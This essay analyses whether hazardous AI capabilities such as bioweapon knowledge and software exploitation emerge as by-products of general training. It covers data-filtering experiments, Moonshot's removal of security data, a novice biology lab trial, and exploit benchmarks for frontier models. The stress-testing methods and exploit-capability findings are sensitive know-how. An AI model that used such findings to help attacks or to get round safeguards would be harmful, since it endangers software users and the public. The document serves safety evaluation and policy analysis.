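Scores on all three hazardous subjects rise with every step up in model size in both families. Across the ten models, trivia scores have a correlation of about 0.96 with biology scores, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line, and about 0.86 with cybersecurity scores. Ten models from two families are a small sample, and the largest models all score so high on trivia that their results barely differ.

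Part of the rise may also come from better test-taking. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the WMDP biology questions right. The smallest Llama model's score of 57 per cent may therefore greatly overstate its biology knowledge.

Models with the same general score can differ in hazardous knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen score the same on trivia, but Qwen scores seven points higher on cybersecurity and three points lower on chemistry. On cybersecurity, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen nearly matches a Llama model more than twelve times its size. Size and trivia scores don't explain these gaps. The most likely cause is each company's training data.

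Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a larger exception. It did well on general tests, but the British and American government institutes that test AI found it much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A model trained this way would learn little about hacking if the answers seldom dealt with it.

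### What a general factor is

Psychologists noticed long ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many of them explain this by a general ability that no test measures directly. The usual name for such a hidden quantity is a latent factor. Applied to AI, the simplest version says that model *i* gets a score on test *j* of

*s*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *m*<sub>*j*</sub> + *λ*<sub>*j*</sub>*g*<sub>*i*</sub> + *e*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

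where *m* is the average score on the test, *g* is the model's general factor, *λ* is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e* is everything else, including luck. Researchers who fit formulas like this to benchmark results usually find one factor that accounts for much of the difference between models. If hazardous tests depend strongly on it, it is tempting to conclude that one underlying ability produces both the useful skill and the hazardous one.

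Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a large public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was probably a stand-in for model size. Larger models are better at nearly everything, so their scores rise together even on tests that have little to do with one another. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a shared ability from correlated scores. Kearns's method lets size influence several separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the existing approach, which extracts its factors from the scores alone.

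In the Llama and Qwen results, for example, biology and cybersecurity scores have a correlation of about 0.96, as high as the one between biology and trivia. The larger models probably learned more about both subjects. It is unlikely that studying viruses taught them to answer security questions.

The cause of the correlation doesn't matter much for forecasting. A company about to train a much larger model on similar data should expect it to know more about dangerous subjects, and can't reasonably call that result unforeseeable. But a company that wants to prevent the result has to know whether changing the data would lower the hazardous score, and it can't learn that from a correlation.

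### Taking biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained a series of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on everything. For the others, the researchers first removed documents related to biological threats. They had a language model compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 research papers, and flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, a little over 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those that looked like ordinary biology. Even the most computationally demanding version of the filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation required.

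The researchers then tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which they never showed the model the options side by side and instead checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

| Test | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% |
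| Biological threats, options shown separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

When the options were shown separately, the filtered model did no better than guessing. When they were shown together, it still beat guessing, but by about 42 per cent less than the unfiltered model did. Some of that remaining lead may again come from test-taking skill, since a model that sees all the options can rule some out. General ability barely changed, and the average score on the general tests was slightly higher with one of the gentler filters than with no filter.

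A model can also have knowledge that it doesn't show, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to bring it out by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subjects, over 10,000 steps. The models were still substantially resistant to this training, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models therefore seem to have lacked the knowledge, rather than having it without showing it.

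The filtered models could still read and apply the missing facts when somebody supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models a paper's abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models then did well, as did the unfiltered model. This limits how much filtering can restrict an agent that can search the web, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model.

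A team at Anthropic reported a similar experiment in August 2025. It used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models on what was left. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering cut the models' margin over guessing by a third. The team found no significant loss in general knowledge or programming.

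Both experiments count against the simplest form of the by-product argument. The models learned about biological threats because their developers had left certain documents in the training data, and models trained without those documents were about as capable in other ways. A developer that knows this, and knows how few resources filtering takes, accepts the hazard if it trains on everything anyway.

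However, the models were small and weak by current standards. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, or learn them from the few documents that a filter misses. The tests also measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through an experiment.

### Moonshot's comparison

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 as the successor to K3. The fullest account is Maier (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. As training went on, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material in the general data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Before releasing the model, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

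The company then tested the model on real flaws that others had recently disclosed in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Given the source code, the finished program and a short hint, the model had to make the program run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0 per cent for the released version and 33 per cent for K3.

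The score rose by 57.5 points from K3 to the unfiltered version and by 48 points from K3 to the released version. About 83 per cent of the gain therefore remained after Moonshot removed the security material, which suggests that general training produced most of the improvement in hacking.

The 83 per cent figure probably overstates the support for that conclusion a little, because a score close to 100 can rise little further. If the three attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard, the chance of success within three attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the chance of success at each attempt. Solving for *p* gives about 12 per cent for K3, 43 per cent for the released model and 54 per cent for the unfiltered one. Measured this way, about 72 per cent of the gain survived. The removal also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, a more noticeable effect than the loss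 of 9.5 points suggests.

Other changes between the two models complicate the comparison with K3. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, which covered hundreds of fields. The model also became better at using tools, planning long tasks and correcting mistakes. All of these help with exploits, so the 48 points don't show what practice at programming alone would produce. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is much cleaner, though Moonshot ran it on its own private test and has an interest in appearing capable and careful.

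The removal was also incomplete in at least two ways. K3 had finished pretraining before Moonshot began filtering, so it kept whatever it had learned about security from the internet. And no filter can completely separate security from programming. Public code contains many changes that fix security flaws, often described only as bug fixes, and a model that studies enough of them will learn what a flaw looks like. A stricter filter could have removed more of the skill, but it would also have removed more ordinary programming.

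The result shows only that most of the improvement did not require the security material. The 83 per cent also doesn't measure general training's share of the gain, because either kind of training alone may produce much of the same improvement. If general training alone took the score to 81, security training alone might have taken it to 75. Each would then appear responsible for most of the gain, and the two shares would add up to well over 100 per cent.

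Moonshot says its reinforcement learning included security tasks, so Maier's claim that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose is too generous. The company may have wanted a model that could test and repair software, but it rewarded success at security work, and some of the unfiltered version's hacking skill came directly from that training. The released version is a better example of hacking skill as a by-product, because Moonshot had tried to remove that reward.

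Moonshot didn't aim to eliminate the skill either. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro still behind private models that had been available to the public for at least three months, and believed that open models help defenders check old code. Moonshot had measured the hazard and reduced it somewhat, so it knew that some remained when it released the model.

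### Facts and skills

These experiments suggest that developers can more easily keep a dangerous capability out of a model when the capability depends on particular facts than when it depends on a skill that ordinary work also trains. A model cannot deduce which mutations a laboratory found in a strain of influenza, so it has to read about them, and only a few documents may contain them. But much of the ability to write exploits can come from reading code, understanding computer memory and debugging, which a model practises whenever it programs.

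O'Brien and colleagues make the related suggestion that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not for propensities, which need no precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably produce well-behaved models, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues did not compare knowledge with skill, so extending the idea to hacking requires other evidence.

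The available results at least point the right way:

| Experiment | Material removed | Score before and after | Share of the lead over guessing that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, options separate | Biological threats | 36.3% to 24.4% | All of it |
| O'Brien and colleagues, options together | Biological threats | 43.0% to 35.4% | 42% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 33.7% to 30.8% | 33% |
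| Moonshot, 2026 | Security material and tasks | 90.5% to 81.0% | 10% |

Guessing scores zero on Moonshot's test, so the whole 90.5 per cent counts as its lead over guessing. The large difference between the first three rows and the last could have several explanations besides the type of hazard. The biology filters worked from the start of pretraining, while Moonshot's came later. The biology models were also much smaller, and their tests asked for facts, while Moonshot's required a model to carry out a task.

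A fairer test would filter biology and security material from the same model's training data, equally strictly and from the start of training. Researchers would then give the model factual and practical tests in each subject. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should fail factual questions about both viruses and known exploits, but should still be able to find a new flaw in a program. If it lost its practical hacking skill too, the stage at which Moonshot filtered its data would be a better explanation than the nature of the hazard.

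Hacking and biology both require facts and skill. A hacker needs some facts, such as how a particular browser arranges its memory, and growing a virus takes skill as well as knowledge. Filtering might therefore keep a model from knowing a specific recipe while leaving it useful to someone who already has one.

### Tool use in a simple game

Filtering is weakest against skills that a model can discover by practice, because there may be no document to remove. OpenAI demonstrated such learning in 2019 with a simulated game of hide-and-seek, played by two teams of agents in a space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for wandering too far away. Neither team earned anything for touching an object,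 and the agents had no human games to copy.

At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to drag boxes across the doorways and lock them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the wall and climb over. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. Each new method gave the other team a new problem to solve, so the game became harder without any change to the rules. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelters.

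The agents weren't rewarded for using tools, but tool use in general was not entirely unintended. OpenAI's researchers wanted to see whether competition would produce complex behaviour, and they had filled the space with objects that the agents could move and lock. The specific trick of box surfing surprised them, because they hadn't realised that their simulation allowed it.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also tested whether playing hide-and-seek helped agents with other tasks, such as counting objects or building a shelter to a plan. Agents that had played the game did better than untrained ones on three tasks out of five, so the general benefit was modest. The agents learned some useful habits from the game, but nothing close to the broad competence of a language model.

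*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them, 16 of them newly reported by the researchers involved. In one, a program called AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard openings that human players had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Deleting human games would not have kept it from learning those openings.

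These anecdotes were chosen because they are surprising, so they can't show how often such discoveries happen. But they illustrate why removing text about hacking may not be enough if a developer still rewards a model for making programs do things. If an exploit is the shortest way to complete a task and the model happens to try it, training will reinforce it. As in the experiment with keys and hammers, though, training can't reinforce an exploit the model never tries, and filtering could at least make the first attempts rarer.

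### From a test score to a laboratory

Active Site's randomised trial tested how much a model's hazardous skill helps someone do harm, which is a separate question from whether the model has the skill. Slightly fewer novices completed the core laboratory tasks with AI than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

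The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. With no training or instructions, they had to work out the method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

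One of these models was OpenAI's o3, which had outscored most expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The novices who could consult it still had no significant advantage. This is the clearest evidence that a model can be less dangerous than its test score suggests.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write biology benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models also made mistakes often, especially when participants asked which DNA fragments to join. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful,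 while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models probably did help somewhat, however. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were consistent with anything from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

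Only nine participants finished the core tasks, so even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the researchers would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. The trial found no significant difference, but that doesn't rule out a small effect.

The result is also weak evidence about other users or later models. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and may gain more than a beginner, and the models of late 2026 are much better than those of mid-2025. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the stages separately instead of taking one product from start to finish.

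Hacking lacks some of these obstacles because an agent can do the work itself. Its user needs no manual skill and can tell it to continue without understanding its output. Moonshot's test comes closer to real harm than a biology quiz does, since the model had to take control of a program and not just describe how. But the model started with the source code and a hint. A real attacker often has neither, and also has to choose a target, move through its network and avoid people watching for intruders. Kimi K3 succeeded on a third of the exploit tasks but on average got only about halfway through the simulated attack on a company.

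## What AI developers were aiming at when capabilities jumped

Moonshot trained the same model with and without security material and compared the results. Developers rarely publish such comparisons, so for most capability jumps the evidence is what a company said it was training for, what people then found the model could do, and what the company did next. The record is fairly full for four cases: writing code, reasoning step by step, troubleshooting virology experiments, and hacking.

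### Code and step-by-step reasoning

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, most of it from web pages. Some of those pages contained code, but OpenAI hadn't set out to build a model that could write programs. Early users and the company's researchers found that GPT-3 could turn a plain description into a short program. In their 2021 paper on its successor, Codex, the researchers wrote that this ability had excited them because they had not explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code.

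GPT-3's accidental programming skill was very weak. It solved none of the 164 small programming problems in a test the researchers wrote. They then trained Codex, a model with 12 billion weights compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, on 159 gigabytes of Python from public repositories. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. In June 2021, about a year after GPT-3 appeared, GitHub offered programmers a coding assistant built on Codex. OpenAI had learned from the accident that the skill was within reach, but deliberate training produced nearly all of it.

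OpenAI gave the same test to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and it solved 11.4 per cent of the problems. Its developers had trained it on a general collection of text, about 8 per cent of which was code. GPT-J was 29 times smaller than GPT-3, so the amount of code in the training data must have mattered more than size. Developers set that amount when they choose the training data, even if they aren't thinking about programming.

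The Codex researchers also considered the hazard and judged that their model did not make malware materially easier to write. But they expected more powerful models to follow and asked for continued study. From 2021, then, any leading developer could have foreseen a link between programming and hacking.

Developers took longer to target step-by-step reasoning. In 2020, players of AI Dungeon noticed that GPT-3 did arithmetic better when they had a character explain each step. Google researchers tested the idea properly in January 2022. When they put eight worked examples in the prompt, its PaLM model solved 57 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 18 per cent when the examples gave only answers. Nobody had changed the model's weights, so it already had this ability before the researchers prompted it this way.

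In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first leading model trained to reason at length through large-scale reinforcement learning. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. By then OpenAI was selling step-by-step reasoning as a product and charging more for it.

Training models to reason also had by-products. In January 2025 DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that it had rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. During training, the model began to write longer chains of reasoning, go back over its work and try other approaches. Other researchers later found that the underlying model occasionally did this before reinforcement learning, so training had probably strengthened a habit that already sometimes worked. The same kind of self-correction sharply raised the odds of success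 in the example of the ten-step break-in.

Some of the jumps that surprised forecasters were deliberate. In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any model would get on a hard mathematics test by June 2022. The median forecast was about 13 per cent. The actual best score was 50 per cent, because Google had set out to improve mathematical skill and had trained a model called Minerva on a large collection of mathematical papers and web pages.

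### Virology

In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, years earlier than the median forecast. It scored 43.8 per cent on the test's 322 questions and beat 94 per cent of the individual virologists on questions in their own fields.

OpenAI had presented o3 as a model for mathematics, programming, science and understanding images. Troubleshooting a failed virus culture draws on science, image understanding and facts from published papers, so o3 could have learned the skill without any exercises in virology. People outside OpenAI, at the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measured the skill.

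OpenAI had warned of something similar in February 2025, when it wrote in its safety report on a research tool called deep research that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It kept improving the models and added safeguards. OpenAI clearly foresaw a hazardous skill, at least in general terms, and accepted it. But it didn't mention troubleshooting in the warning or predict how well o3 would do.

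Anthropic has since advertised part of this skill. When it launched a life sciences version of its service in October 2025, it said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, against 0.79 for people. Understanding how a protocol works is closely related to working out why it failed. Anthropic sells the general skill but tries to withhold its most hazardous use by blocking many requests about dangerous pathogens.

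### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, because of its hacking skills, offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, and that they resulted from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They added that the same improvements had made the model better at both fixing flaws and exploiting them.

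The team's method needed little expertise. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and reported either a flaw or that it had found none. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

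Anthropic's staff noticed the skill first. During training, the company had seen signs that the model's general abilities would be very strong. It allowed wide internal use from 24 February only after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. According to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, a member of the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models by using them to attack systems, said they knew the model was different "within hours".

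Some accounts have turned Anthropic's statement into a stronger one. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. Carlini and colleagues did not write that. Their sentence is compatible with several kinds of training:

- The model read about security only in ordinary web text, and no exercise rewarded security work.
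- Some exercises rewarded it for finding or repairing flaws, and it learned to exploit them as a side effect.
- A few exercises rewarded exploits, but Anthropic included them for another reason, such as general practice at programming.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety report published the same day, doesn't show which of these is right. Its section on training data lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It adds that Anthropic removed duplicates, filtered the data with classifiers, and then did substantial further training. The section doesn't list the tasks in that further training, and the term "private datasets" could refer to accounting problems or broken programs.

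Anthropic's earlier work casts doubt on the strongest reading, that Mythos Preview's hacking skills were wholly unintended. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), published six months before Mythos Preview, described Claude's hacking skills up to then as "byproducts of developing generally useful AI assistants". It then explained that Anthropic had assigned a small research team to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation and malware. Anthropic may have dropped this work before it trained Mythos Preview, but it would have had little reason to, since it had just called defensive skills urgent. If it continued the work, Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws was partly intended, and only its skill at exploiting them was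 a by-product.

### How large the jump was

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It almost never produced a working exploit by itself. Existing public tests of exploitation were too easy to show how much better Mythos Preview was, but university researchers soon published two harder ones. *ExploitGym* gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. *ExploitBench* uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each of 16 stages toward running code of the attacker's choosing. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for both.

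| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: successes with the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitGym: successes with any flaw | 36 | 226 |
| ExploitBench: flaws that led to running the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Simulated attack on a company: average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

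The first four rows, which count finished exploits, show much larger jumps than the last two. We would expect this if many steps must go right for an exploit to work. *ExploitGym* estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws can be exploited in the intended way, or about 584 of the 898. Opus 4.6 therefore succeeded on about 2.6 per cent of the feasible tasks and Mythos Preview on about 27 per cent. If every exploit took ten equally hard steps, raising the success rate per step from 69 to 88 per cent would produce that tenfold gain.

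ExploitBench supports this reading because it scores the stages of an exploit. Every model could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 and later models made some progress inside V8's protected area of memory, but only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of it, which it did for more than half the flaws. Someone with this test in February could have seen Opus 4.6's partial progress. The test didn't exist yet, which is partly why the capability seemed to arrive abruptly.

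The 181 Firefox exploits show Mythos Preview's reliability more than its range. Anthropic gave the model 50 kinds of crash to start from, but nearly every successful attempt used the same two flaws. When the testers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which would have made a real attack harder.

Independent testers found a smaller but real advance. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model was the first to complete its simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. But no one was defending the simulated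 network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On this index, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

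It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May, but Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and any good model with that budget would have found many. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

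Anthropic had announced work on finding flaws and said it was avoiding work on advanced exploitation, yet its next big model clearly pulled ahead in exploitation. This supports the company's explanation, but less strongly than it might, because performance at finding flaws was already near the limit of what the tests could measure. Exploitation also started from almost nothing, which left far more room for a dramatic gain.

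Epoch AI noticed a difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview that testers had used, an early internal one and the one that partners received in April. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the April version was much better. A large part of the jump therefore came late in training, when developers usually give models tasks and reward success. If Anthropic had used security exercises, most of their effect would have appeared at this stage, but general practice at long programming tasks would have produced the same pattern.

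### Whether general ability jumped too

If hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, it should jump when general ability does. A large jump in hacking skill alone would suggest that developers had trained the model specifically for hacking.

Anthropic measured general ability with its own index, which applies Epoch AI's method to hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one straight line to its leading models' scores up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Depending on the date chosen, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading to Mythos Preview as they had earlier.

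A ratio of slopes can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's figure of seven months, but it can be converted. If ability grows *r* times as fast as before for *t* months, a model ends up

(*r* − 1) × *t*

months ahead of the old trend. A ratio of 4.3 over the two months since Opus 4.6 would put Mythos Preview 6.6 months ahead. A ratio of 1.86 over four months would put it 3.4 months ahead. These pairings are only illustrations, but both results are inside Epoch AI's interval for hacking. On this rough comparison, Mythos Preview's hacking skill didn't clearly outrun its general ability.

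The comparison is weak evidence. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its general score has a wide margin of error, and Anthropic found that the size of the bend depended heavily on which benchmarks it included. Some of those benchmarks may also test programming closely related to security, in which case the two measures would rise together because they test similar skills.

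Anthropic attributes the faster progress to specific advances by its human researchers, made with little help from AI. It interviewed the people involved and gave outside reviewers some details, but it calls the advances too sensitive to publish. This part fits the accretion account poorly, because Anthropic describes a few identifiable discoveries at a company trying to advance general ability as far as it could. A firm that only wanted a better coding assistant would have used the same discoveries, though it might not have paid researchers to look for them.

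### From by-product to target

In all four cases, somebody noticed a useful skill that developers had not clearly aimed for in training, and developers later began to train for it or sell it. Earlier technologies, too, were often discovered by accident and then developed deliberately.

| Skill | What developers were training for | Who noticed | When it became a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, 2020 | Predicting general text | Users and OpenAI's researchers | 2021, with Codex |
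| Step-by-step reasoning, 2020 | Predicting general text | Players of a game, then Google's researchers | By 2024, with o1 |
| Virology troubleshooting, 2025 | General reasoning and science | Outside test makers | Partly, in products for biologists from late 2025 |
| Finding software flaws, by 2025 | General assistance and programming | Developers, competition teams and criminals | October 2025 at Anthropic, February 2026 at OpenAI |
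| Writing exploits, 2026 | Programming, reasoning and autonomy, by Anthropic's account | Anthropic's red team | Unclear |

Once developers target a skill, they can't describe later gains in it as simply a by-product, even if general improvements cause most of them. OpenAI reached this point with finding software vulnerabilities in February 2026. In December 2025, it presented GPT-5.2-Codex as its strongest model yet for cybersecurity, though still below the "High" level in its safety rules. As a precaution, OpenAI classed its next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it was also the first model the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities".

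It is hard to tell how much this training added. The new model scored 77.6 per cent on a set of hacking exercises, up from 67.4 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of ordinary work at a computer's command line, rose more, from 64.0 to 77.3 per cent, while its score on a software engineering test hardly changed. Better use of the command line would help with hacking exercises, so the hacking score might have risen without the new training.

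By April, OpenAI had been training models to find flaws for at least two months. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack. The institute concluded that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. Yet Epoch AI found the April version of Mythos Preview much better at exploits than GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for exploits. This suggests that general capability mattered more than a declared interest in security, but only weakly, because the two companies differ in many other ways.

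### Whether hacking skill had become a product

By the end of 2026, both companies had programmes that gave security workers better access to these skills. This doesn't show that the companies had aimed for the skills in training, because there can be a market for a skill that developers didn't set out to produce.

Anthropic created Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview, after finding that the model was too risky to release and looking for a safe use for it. The programme is good evidence that the model's skill at security had value, but weak evidence that anyone had planned it. It also changed Anthropic's incentives, because its partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were customers who would want the next model to be even better at security.

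OpenAI's programmes began earlier in the process. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it was already testing Aardvark, an agent that looks for security flaws, which it described as the first of a planned set of security products. It also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work and opened a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI said it needed to check who its users were because a request to find flaws in "my code" looks the same whether the person wants to repair the program or attack it. Finding flaws had become a product goal at OpenAI by February 2026, since the company had trained the skill, named products after it and recruited customers for it.

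Specialised models are weaker evidence that developers were aiming for new capabilities than their names suggest. In April OpenAI offered verified defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it described as a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. OpenAI wanted thousands of legitimate defenders to have access, which SecurityBrief UK contrasted with Anthropic's small group of partners. Much of the difference between GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.4 was therefore in which requests the model would refuse, which is a matter of propensity rather than capability. A model that refuses less can look far more skilled to its users without having learned anything new. However, OpenAI also advertised new abilities, such as analysing programs without their source code.

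It is harder to say whether writing exploits had become a goal. Defenders use working exploits to prove that a flaw matters, and Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to this. A developer that wants fewer false alarms has a commercial reason to reward exploits in training, but neither company has announced that it does so. Shortly after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public and said it had experimented with reducing that model's hacking skills during training.

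### From Mythos Preview to Astra

OpenAI was already watching for cybersecurity skill when it developed its next large model, Astra. In August 2026, with Astra still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its rules. A model reaches that level if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

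By September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the standard. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Because the flaws in that test were public and Astra might have read about them, OpenAI built another version from 20 more recent flaws. While working on these, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit. In tests directed by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

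OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It first gave only a group of testers access to the model's strongest hacking skills, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whatever OpenAI intended when it began training Astra, it foresaw a dangerous capability by August and chose in September to release the model with restrictions.

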